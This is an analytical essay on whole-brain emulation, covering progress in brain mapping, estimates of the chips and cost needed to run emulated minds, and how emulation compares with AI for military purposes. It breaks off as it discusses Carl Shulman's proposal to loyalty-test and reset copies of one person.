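# Strategic and military implications of whole-brain emulation and mind uploading

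## What is a whole-brain emulation, and how close is anyone to making one?

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Writers use the word both for the process and for the mind that results, and "mind uploading" means making an emulation of a person by any method. Nobody has made one of a human being. States have reason to think about it anyway, because a mind in this form is a file, and whoever holds a file can copy it, save it, reset it, speed it up, merge it with another or lose it to a thief. Each of these has a possible military use:

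- Copying means starting a second running instance, identical at first and diverging with experience. An air force with one outstanding pilot could put the same pilot in a thousand aircraft.
- Saving means storing a record of the emulation at one moment, a saved state, from which its owner can restart it. A headquarters could restore a staff officer after a missile destroyed the computer.
- Resetting means ending a running copy and restarting from an earlier saved state, so that the mind forgets everything since. A ministry could show an adviser a secret file, take the advice and wipe the memory.
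- Speeding up means running the emulation faster than a living brain. At a hundred times normal speed, a planner would get about four days of thought out of an hour.
- Merging, or coalescence, means linking two or more minds so that each can use what the others know; in the extreme they become one mind. A gunner could know what a scout had seen without waiting for a report.
- Stealing means taking a copy without permission, which may leave the original in place and the owner unaware. A spy could carry off an enemy general's mind and never touch the general.

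Computers already copy, save and restart ordinary programs, so they could do the same with the first working emulation. Its speed would depend on hardware and its price. Merging two emulations would be harder, because engineers would have to understand how brains store knowledge well enough to combine what two of them know, and no laboratory has a method for that.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but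 if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters to a government that wants information the person never wrote down, or wants to know what the person would do in a new situation.

Philosophers dispute whether an emulation would be conscious, and whether a person whose brain was scanned would survive as the emulation or die and leave a replica. Most of the strategic arguments depend only on the emulation behaving as the original did. A copied pilot who flies as the original flew is equally useful to an air force whether or not the copy feels anything. Arguments about who would volunteer for scanning and what protection an emulation deserves do depend on the philosophical answers.

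### The map and the rules

Making an emulation takes two things, a map of the brain and the rules by which its neurons respond and change.

The map, called a connectome, shows the neurons in a brain and the connections, or synapses, between them. The established way to see synapses is electron microscopy of dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, remove it, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one. Software aligns the photographs and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct the tracing errors, which is called proofreading. Scanning with present methods therefore destroys the brain. A government that wanted to emulate its best general would have to kill the general or wait for the general to die, so it could not have both the living general and the emulation.

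Mapping neurons has become much faster and cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing one fruit-fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work in a 2018 project and about 19 minutes in the later effort that finished the whole brain. They estimate that the full cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. They also cite an estimate that imaging one human brain within a decade would occupy about 30,000 electron microscopes and produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of raw images (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that synapses and labelled proteins are visible under light microscopes, may be cheaper, but nobody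 has tried it at anything near the scale of a human brain.

Even a perfect map of the brain's wiring would not show what the neurons do. How strongly one cell excites or inhibits the next depends on transmitters, receptors and ion channels, and electron microscopy records little about these. Signals also travel outside the wiring. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the heads of living worms and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the paths the connectome suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. Researchers normally fill in what the map lacks by recording activity in a living brain and adjusting the model until it matches the recording.

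The other part of the rules is learning. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and the brain also grows and prunes connections. A model with the map and the firing rules but without the rules for these changes could imitate the person scanned only briefly. It might answer a few questions in character, but nothing that happened to it would leave a lasting trace. The nearest human case is a patient with severe amnesia who can hold a conversation but has no memory of it an hour later. Some changes in synapses take effect within seconds, so the model might fail even during a conversation. An interrogator could perhaps use such a model, but an army could not teach it a new weapon or have it follow a campaign. Resetting it would also achieve little, because it would have retained so little since the scan.

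### From worms to mice

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 if overlapping fields are included. They reviewed work on five animals and scored the existing models on ten dimensions, and no model scored high on all ten. The table shows the state of the field as they describe it.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | Neurons recorded at once | Notable models |
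|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten individual maps | About half | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Up to about 80% | Single circuits, one of them driving a robot |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Much of the brain, but not cell by cell | Whole brain, simplified neurons |
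| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 | 86 billion simplified neurons, wiring estimated |

Slow progress on the worm, which has the smallest nervous system anyone has studied closely, should make enthusiasts more cautious. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to build a digital worm since 2011. The most integrated model so far, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical. Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. Their networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Extending that to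 roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if the trend they measured holds. The networks received no information about what the worm was sensing, so the result is better evidence of how hard neural activity is to forecast than of how well a true emulation would perform.

Modelling the fly brain has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the finished connectome of a female fly into a working model of the whole brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when it crosses a threshold. The team tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, to fit known feeding behaviour. When they tested the model against 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming, it matched 91% of them. The success of such a crude model is good evidence that wiring accounts for a large part of a brain's function, at least for reflex-like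 behaviour in an insect.

The 91% figure has since been used to describe a different system. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026) credited the new system with 91% behavioural accuracy and attributed the number to Andregg. Human Progress reposted an announcement that gives 95%, though for the earlier model without a body. Of these numbers, only the 91% reported by Shiu and colleagues has a documented test behind it, and their model also had no body, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of the virtual fly in the video.

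Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. It describes a loop joining the Shiu model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to an existing physics simulation of a fly's body. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then converts the activity of a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves for 15 milliseconds and the loop repeats. The engineers chose these links between brain and body partly by hand and did not get them from a scan. Separate controllers, trained beforehand to imitate real flies, produce the walking movements. Learning, plasticity, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and the activity of the visual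 system, though prominent in the video, has little effect on what the fly does.

A critical essay that followed, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argued that the demonstration cannot show whether the emulated brain was doing anything useful. The body model could already walk, groom and feed, so a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. This seems right, and it holds however much biology one thinks an emulation needs. Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. The essay replied that on such a scale the models Eon borrowed were already partial uploads.

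Some of what Eon lacked has now been mapped. In September 2026 a team led by Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published the connectome of a male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest connectome to date by number of neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, the brain and cord come from a single animal and form one continuous map, so a modeller could follow a signal from the eye to the motor neurons without combining data from two flies. With a companion map of a female's brain and cord, researchers can start to measure how much individuals differ, which anyone hoping to emulate a particular person will need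 to know.

The map does not contain learning rules, but researchers have made progress on those too. Januszewski and Jain also describe a study, led from Columbia University, that combined a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to model how the circuit learns to predict its own sensory input. They call it the most complete mechanistic account of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, though it covers only one circuit with one function. They also report a preliminary dataset that joins activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva. Researchers could use this kind of data to work out how structure determines function.

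Researchers have densely mapped only fragments of the mouse brain. The largest is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, mapped by MICrONS, a consortium set up by a US intelligence research agency. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected about 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres. Projects now under way aim to map ten cubic millimetres, 2 to 3% of the brain. For the newest mouse map, 刘 (2026) reports in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* ("Most detailed map of the mouse motor cortex completed") that Swiss and American scientists used 547 tracing experiments to divide the motor cortex into 16 areas, each with its own pattern of outputs. The map is useful for studying motor disease, but it shows only which regions send signals where and does not resolve the wiring synapse by synapse.

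### The human brain

The most prominent human-scale result is a simulation of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Lu and colleagues ran it on 14,012 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 65 to 118.8 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired, so one second of brain activity took up to about two minutes. The model matched brain-scan signals across the cortex with a correlation of 0.75, but it did not reproduce any particular person's brain. Lu and colleagues estimated the wiring from MRI and other scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimetres across. They gave the whole brain 47.8 trillion synapses, although the best count for the neocortex alone is about 164 trillion. The experiment shows that present hardware can simulate a human-sized network of simplified parts.

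The largest sample of real human wiring comes from a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. The piece measures about one cubic millimetre, and its data take up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 neurons in it. The first release included 104 neurons that people had fully checked, which took more than three and a half hours per neuron.

With enough money, scanning could in principle be scaled up to a whole human brain, because dead tissue can be preserved while it is scanned. No known method could record the activity of every neuron in a living one. Light scatters in deep tissue, electrodes reach only the cells beside them, and the genetic engineering behind the best animal experiments is not an option in people. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. If they are right, a human emulation will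 have to infer what each cell does from its shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned from small animals in which scientists can measure everything. No one can yet do that for a whole brain of any size. More money for scanning would not solve this problem, which is more fundamental than a shortage of microscopes.

A project announced in November 2026 takes a different approach. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford scientists plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though questions remain about whether the result would be feasible or useful. A model fitted to recordings would probably count as a simulation under the definition above, unless it also reproduced the brain's underlying mechanisms. The term "digital twin" can hide this difference. IFLScience's *How Close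 Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for a re-creation of a single brain that can learn and adapt like the original, and no current system comes close to that.

How much detail an emulation needs is unsettled, and any estimate of when one could be built depends on the answer. Readers replying to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagreed on this. One pointed out that artificial neural networks still work after engineers prune them, round off their numbers or inject noise, and suggested that brains, which evolved to run in noisy conditions, should tolerate rough copying at least as well. Another answered that such errors are mostly independent of one another, whereas leaving out a signalling pathway distorts the whole brain at once, as a tiny dose of LSD does. The second point matters especially for military uses, because fear and exhaustion work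 partly through such chemical pathways. An emulated officer who passed every routine test might still malfunction in combat.

### When it might happen

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, estimated that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly were three to eight years away. It put a human emulation at "likely a few decades" away and said it would need something like an entire data centre to run. One of the institute's investigators co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so the two sources are not independent. Eon is more ambitious, and plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. By contrast, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says that much of the fly research community thinks uploading even a fly is probably decades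 away. These timelines differ partly because each side has a different standard in mind. The essay's standard is a fly that can do everything the original could, indefinitely and in situations it has never encountered.

Eon's two-year timeline for the mouse is very hard to believe, because current projects have allowed more time than that to map a fortieth of the mouse brain. In 2009 Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, made a similarly ambitious forecast, saying that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. By 2024 the project had modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, with connections inferred largely from how close the cells were to each other.

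Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, doubts that anyone now living should expect whole-brain emulation. In a 2015 essay for the *New York Times*, he argued that a connectome would not be nearly enough, because each synapse is a complex molecular machine whose state keeps changing, and that re-creating an individual mind might be thousands or even millions of years away. Mapping has since advanced faster than the essay would have led readers to expect. His main objection has held up better, because the connectomes of 2026 still contain very little of that molecular detail.

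"A few decades" is therefore an informed guess by people who work on the problem, not the result of a calculation that outsiders could check. The plausible range runs from the 2040s to never. AI has already sped up the tracing of neurons, and faster AI could bring the date forward, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. The first solid sign of progress would be an emulated fly that learns to avoid a smell as living flies do, without being programmed to avoid it.

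## How many emulated minds could a state run, and would AI do the same work first?

Copying an emulation would cost almost nothing, since the file would be only a few petabytes, but every running copy would need its own computers. The size of an emulated army therefore depends on how much hardware each mind needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay by djbinder, a user of the online forum LessWrong, estimates this step by step. The AI model Claude drafted most of the appendix with the detailed arithmetic. The multiplications are correct, but several of the inputs are guesses, and nobody has run a system like the one the essay describes.

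### The hardware for one mind

The calculation starts from a fairly detailed model whose computing needs Zanichelli and colleagues had worked out. The model divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, lets each synapse briefly strengthen or weaken with use, and updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each of the brain's 86 billion neurons requires 3.45 million operations a second, and each of its 170 trillion synapses requires 80,000. The total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses.

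Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second, but only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, as AI models do. A brain model is sparse and irregular, so it would have to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which perform 67 trillion. At that rate, one mind needs 209,000 chips. Moving data is an even bigger problem than arithmetic, because updating every synapse at every step would require the chips to read about 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) from memory each second. That raises the requirement to between 400,000 and a million chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware obstacles for mammal-sized brains.

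This baseline omits long-term learning. Adding it roughly doubles both the operations and the memory.

The large saving comes from updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, and then calculating in one step how much it has changed since the last signal. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so under the old method more than 99.9% of updates happen when no signal has arrived. The new method takes about 100 operations per signal, compared with 80,000 a second under the old one, so the work done on synapses falls several hundredfold. The whole simulation speeds up only 10 to 50 times, because chips handle scattered events badly and the neurons themselves still need updating at every step. Storing numbers less precisely doubles the speed again. With all these savings, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic.

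But they could not hold the brain in memory. A program that skips idle synapses still has to store them, and they take up about 3.5 petabytes when learning is included. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one emulation needs about 40,000 chips. Deleting weak synapses reduces this to 20,000 in djbinder's central case and 10,000 in the optimistic one. At $2 per chip per hour, a typical rental price, the central case costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

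Deletion is the weakest step in this estimate. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after it, and a weak synapse may be part of a memory that only one person has. An air force that wanted a competent pilot might accept the loss, but an interrogator looking for a single fact could not. The interrogator would do better to leave out long-term learning, which would let the full set of synapses fit on about 21,000 chips. H100-equivalents are also an imprecise unit here, because AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the source of the world totals used below, converts chips by processing speed, and a newer chip that is several times faster may not have several times the memory.

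The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100 equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. That is roughly 670 watts each, so one emulated mind running on 20,000 of them would draw about 13 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain.

### Why it could not run much faster than a person

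Hardware of this kind could not run an emulation at a hundred times normal speed. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds. Each step depends on the one before, so all 20,000 chips have to finish a step and exchange results before any can start the next. At normal speed they have 100 microseconds to do this, but at a hundred times normal speed they would have only one. Updating the 4.3 million or so neurons on each chip takes about 11 microseconds.

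At five times normal speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds. The neurons take 11 of those, which leaves nine for synapses and messages. At ten times normal speed, a step lasts only ten microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. A state could spread the neurons over more chips, but each emulation would then cost more. At a hundred times normal speed, the whole step would have to fit into one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

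The limit on messages is probably less strict than this suggests. Signals in a real brain take time to travel along nerve fibres, and simulation programs already use this delay to send messages in batches. Purpose-built chips might also help. But Lu and colleagues' human-sized simulation ran at least 65 times slower than real time, even with much simpler neurons. An emulation at five times normal speed would run more than 300 times faster than that. The fivefold ceiling is calculated for present hardware and already assumes a large improvement on any measured speed.

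A fivefold speedup would still matter in a crisis, because a cabinet with an hour to decide could get five hours of one adviser's thought. But human opponents could match much of that gain by putting more people on the problem, at least where the work can be divided.

### The size of a force

At the end of 2026 the world probably had about 40 million H100-equivalents. djbinder takes this figure from AI 2027's forecast, which reaches 100 million in December 2027. Measured sales support it fairly well. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 15 million at the start of 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a rate that would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026. AI 2027's slower rate of 2.25 times a year would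 bring it to 34 million.

If a state wanted 500 copies of its best staff officer, at 20,000 chips each, it would need 10 million chips, a quarter of the world's stock. The chips would cost $20 million an hour, or $175 billion a year, more than all but a handful of countries spend on their armed forces. They would also use more electricity than New York City. If the copies ran at five times normal speed and did not need sleep, they would do the work of 2,500 people on duty around the clock, about the strength of a small brigade.

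An air force that used copies of one outstanding pilot to fly a thousand aircraft would need half the chips in the world. Each copy would fill a data centre, so it could not be carried on board and would have to fly its aircraft by radio link, which an enemy can jam.

Few governments could assemble even the smaller force. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so the United States would have to rent or requisition private chips and interrupt their existing work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share at about 11%. That share of the 2026 stock would run about 220 emulated people, and probably fewer, because the forecast measures share by electrical power and Chinese chips tend to do less computation per watt. The same forecast assumes about 5%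 for Europe in 2031, which would run 100 emulated people on the 2026 stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind, one of the two best-equipped laboratories, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That whole fleet could run 50 to 125 emulated people.

These totals depend heavily on how far engineers can simplify the model. The table applies different assumptions to the same 40 million chips.

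| Assumption | H100-equivalents per copy | Copies the world could run | Cost per copy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program updates every synapse at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | 40–100 | $800,000–$2 million |
| Program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives | 40,000 | 1,000 | $80,000 |
| Same, with some weak synapses deleted | 20,000 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Same, with most weak synapses deleted | 10,000 | 4,000 | $20,000 |
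| Central case compressed a further 1,000 times | 20 | 2 million | $40 |

The last row is instead based on the computing needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough. That is nearly a thousand times less than the detailed model needs. If the computing needed for an emulation could be cut by the same factor, a state with a quarter of the world's chips could run half a million copies, each costing less per hour than many professionals earn.

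It is doubtful that anything that small could still be a particular person. Twenty H100s hold 1.6 terabytes in total, less than a tenth of a bit for each synapse in the brain. A model of that size could not record every synapse individually, so it would have to represent the person in a more compact form that nobody has found. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities, possibly by different methods, not what is needed to reproduce one person's memories.

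The most likely method is distillation, in which engineers train a small neural network to imitate a large one, in this case the full emulation. Imitating the emulation's next few seconds of behaviour might take fairly little compute. Imitating how its beliefs and memories change over months would probably require running the full emulation for months or years to generate training examples, so djbinder could not usefully estimate how much compute distillation would save. A distilled emulation would also be closer to a simulation than to a true emulation. For example, a distilled emulation of a pilot might fly like the pilot but know nothing about the pilot's childhood.

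Growth in the chip stock before emulation arrives could change the totals as much as compression could, so the 2026 stock is only a yardstick. If the stock grew by 30% a year, far below the recent rate, and emulation arrived in 2046, the world could run about 380,000 copies at 20,000 chips each. A state planning for the 2040s therefore cannot rule out large emulated forces on hardware grounds alone.

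Earlier writers more or less took such forces for granted. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, by Anna Salamon, discussed emulations that could run fast and in many copies because they are software. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which emulated people soon outnumber biological ones. At 20,000 chips each, eight billion emulations would need four million times the present stock of chips, or four thousand times with the thousandfold compression. Nobody in Hanson's world has built artificial general intelligence, which also bears on military uses.

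### Which would come first?

If AI can do the work of soldiers and staff officers, a state has little reason to emulate them. This is the most serious objection to military emulation, and recent forecasts have strengthened it.

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, expects a human emulation by the late 2040s if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars and allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Forecasts for AI are much nearer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg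 reported that month that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the thinking an ordinary person can do, at about 65% by the same date. People who work on AI may be too optimistic about it, but even if these forecasts are fifteen years too early, AI would still come first.

Specialists held a similar view when AI was far weaker. Participants in a 2011 workshop run by the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, put the chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation at 85%. They reasoned that anyone who understood the brain's parts well enough to emulate them would know enough to build something simpler on the same principles. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, a reader of the workshop's report objected that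 building a mind from artificial neurons should be about as hard, compared with making the neurons, as building one from transistors is compared with making the transistors. Another reader answered that evolution had already adapted neurons for building minds, and that engineers would have a working example to copy.

The workshop's ordering looks right, but AI took a different route. Neural networks began as an imitation of the brain, and early image-recognition systems also borrowed from it, but the advances behind current models, including the transformer design used in language models, owe little or nothing to neuroscience. Slow progress in brain mapping therefore does not hold AI back.

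AI could in turn bring emulation forward, but the laboratory work would still take time. Neurons grown to study learning need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want at least two batches, one to work out the rules of learning and one to check them. They would then have to scan and emulate a mouse, check whether the emulation behaved like the original, correct the errors and prepare a human brain. djbinder's most optimistic estimate for all this is about six months from the arrival of AGI, and more than a year is more likely. Very capable AI could find a new shortcut, though growing cells and soaking tissue in chemicals would be hard to speed up. Either way, a state that got emulation early would probably have used powerful AI to get it, and would still have that AI.

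### How the two compare

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and runs at one to five times human speed would do the same amount of work for $8,000 to $40,000. AI costs far less than either. A frontier model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated analyst who took several hours to write it would cost $100,000 or more. This comparison is crude because the memos might differ in quality, but better writing is unlikely to justify a cost about a million times higher.

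The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. The 10 million chips needed for 500 emulated officers could run 625,000 to 1.25 million copies. Even if models in 2030 need 100 chips per copy, the chips for one emulation could run about 200 copies. Faster chips would not remove AI's advantage, since AI would run on them too.

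An army would also find AI easier to improve than an emulation. Developers can retrain an AI for a new weapon, shrink it to fit inside a drone or remove an unwanted behavior, and then run thousands of tests. An emulation copies a brain that evolved to work with a body, and much of that brain does work that a planner or pilot in a computer would not need. Altering it safely would take more knowledge than emulating it did. Common antidepressants change people's emotional responses, and a single small genetic variation measurably affects how people think. An error of that size in an emulation's learning rules could, in djbinder's view, produce someone who was "effectively drunk or insane".

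It is disputed whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that people have long experience of understanding one another and that an emulation would probably inherit human motives. It adds that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and that their motives might not survive such a strange environment. A defence minister might still prefer a copy of a general with thirty years of loyal service to a system trained by a company. But djbinder argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside an AI model and will have put far more effort into testing it. The general's service record is also only evidence of how the general behaved with a body, colleagues and a career.

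### Three replies

If governments agreed to stop building more capable AI and kept to the agreement for long enough, emulated experts might become the best minds a state could add. djbinder gives about a 1% chance that emulations are useful for reducing the dangers of AI and that the world also agrees on a halt, multiplying a 10% guess for each. These guesses concern safety, not war. Even with a halt, existing AI would remain available, and it is already much cheaper than an emulation would be. A halt that came soon would also deprive emulation researchers of AI help that might shorten their work from decades to a year or two. And a government could hardly run 500 emulations without owning 10 million chips on which it could secretly train AI, so any agreement that limited chips would also limit emulated armies.

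States might also run emulations because they want human judgement in some decisions, above all the decision to kill, whatever AI can do. Many people want humans to make such decisions, and law may come to require it. But living officers can supply that judgement for $200 an hour, and AI can help them prepare. An emulated officer would add something only where decisions came too fast or were too numerous for living people, and at a maximum of five times human speed, it would not add much. In missile defence, where an operator may have only seconds, an emulation would still be slow compared with a machine. It is also unclear whether a law requiring a human decision would accept one made by an emulation.

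The strongest reply is that some tasks need one particular person. An AI model trained on a scientist's papers can do similar science, but it cannot supply a password the scientist never wrote down. Authority can also be personal. If a constitution gave a president's emulation the power to command after the president's death, a better strategist could not take its place, because officers would obey the emulation for its office and not for the quality of its advice.

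Such tasks also avoid most of the cost problem, because they need only one or a few copies. An emulation that kept every synapse and ran on 40,000 chips would cost about $2 million a day. Several governments could pay that for the memories of an enemy's chief weapons designer. Their obstacles would be obtaining the brain and reproducing it accurately enough.

### Which military uses survive

The table sorts the main proposals by whether AI could do the same job, assuming that AI at least matches human experts before emulation works.

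| Proposed use | Could AI do it instead? | Does the case for emulation survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of identical pilots or soldiers | Yes, at far lower cost and on board the vehicle | No |
| Large staffs of analysts or weapons researchers | Yes | No |
| Planning at many times human speed | Yes, and faster | No |
| Linking minds so that units share what they know | Mostly, since AI systems can share data directly | Only if the minds have to be human |
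| An adviser who forgets secrets after each meeting | Yes, since software of any kind can be reset | Only for one adviser's own judgement |
| Predicting or impersonating an enemy leader | Partly, from speeches, messages and records | Partly |
| Preserving the skills of a few rare specialists | Partly, by rediscovering what they knew | Partly |
| Keeping a dead leader's authority in force | No, if the law recognises the emulation | Yes |
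| Recovering a person's unrecorded knowledge | No | Yes |

In the cases in the middle, an emulation's advantage over AI depends on how much about the person has been recorded. For a head of state who has given speeches for decades, an AI imitation may predict the next move nearly as well as an emulation would, and a spy service could build one without access to the leader's brain. For a secretive commander with no public record, the emulation would have a much larger advantage. Similarly, AI could probably rediscover most of what a missile engineer knows, because the physics is the same for everyone, but it could not work out which of several possible faults the engineer had noticed in a particular warhead and told nobody about.

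Uploaded civilians do not fit in the table, because people might choose emulation to survive an illness or live longer, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Cheap AI labour would not remove that motive. A shortage of chips would delay civilian uploading, since a city of a million emulations at 20,000 chips each would need 500 times the world's present stock.

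## What would copying people do for armies, police and command?

AI would probably do most soldiers' work more cheaply than copied people could, but a ruler may care more about soldiers' obedience than their cost. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that a government could choose one person, test their loyalty far more thoroughly than anyone can test a living recruit's, and then fill its army, civil service and police with copies of that person. Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, gave a few pages of reasoning with no data or formal model, so all of it is conjecture, though some steps are much more plausible than others.

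### From one mind to an army

Shulman's procedure would run roughly like this:

1. Technicians save the emulation at regular intervals and find the state in which it works best, when it is rested, attentive and not yet bored.
2. They start copies of that state, put them through psychological tests and staged situations, and examine the running software for signs of disloyalty.
3. They start as many copies of the best state as there are posts to fill.
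4. They delete each copy after a short term of work and start a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience can change its loyalties.

Storing an emulated person's state when they are rested and alert, then running copies from it, would get more work out of the same computer. Someone who works eight hours a day leaves two-thirds of the day unused, so a series of fresh copies could do three times as much. Avoiding the hours when the person is tired or distracted would add to that. Shulman expected a severalfold gain on tasks that take less than an hour. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) puts the gain at a factor of two or three for "spurs", copies that start when a working day begins and end or retire by its close.

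The drawback is that deleting a copy also deletes what it has learned. Shulman suggests saving again partway through. An intelligence analyst could spend a week studying one harbour, and technicians could then save the briefed analyst and start a copy for each new photograph. But the analyst will have changed slightly since passing the loyalty tests. A week of reading about a massacre may change someone's mind about a war, so testers would have to repeat the tests on each new saved state.

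Shulman also suggests improving the template. Trainers could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, though he expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Present hardware could run only a few copies at a time, so an army would have to experiment slowly.

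The loyalty tests are the most original part of the scheme. A living officer who has been offered a fake bribe will be wary of the next one, but an emulated officer could be reset to the same saved state after each test, and so face a thousand slightly different bribes without remembering any of them. The results would be very good evidence of how that saved state behaves in situations the testers have thought of. Examining the software would add little for a long time, because nobody can read loyalty from a brain model.

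Testing would also change how copies behave. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, and so to suspect a test whenever anything unusual happens. He thinks this would make them especially loyal at those times. It probably would, but it would also make the tests harder to interpret. A copy that refuses a bribe because it suspects a test may still take one when it is sure the offer is real.

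### Who would agree to deletion?

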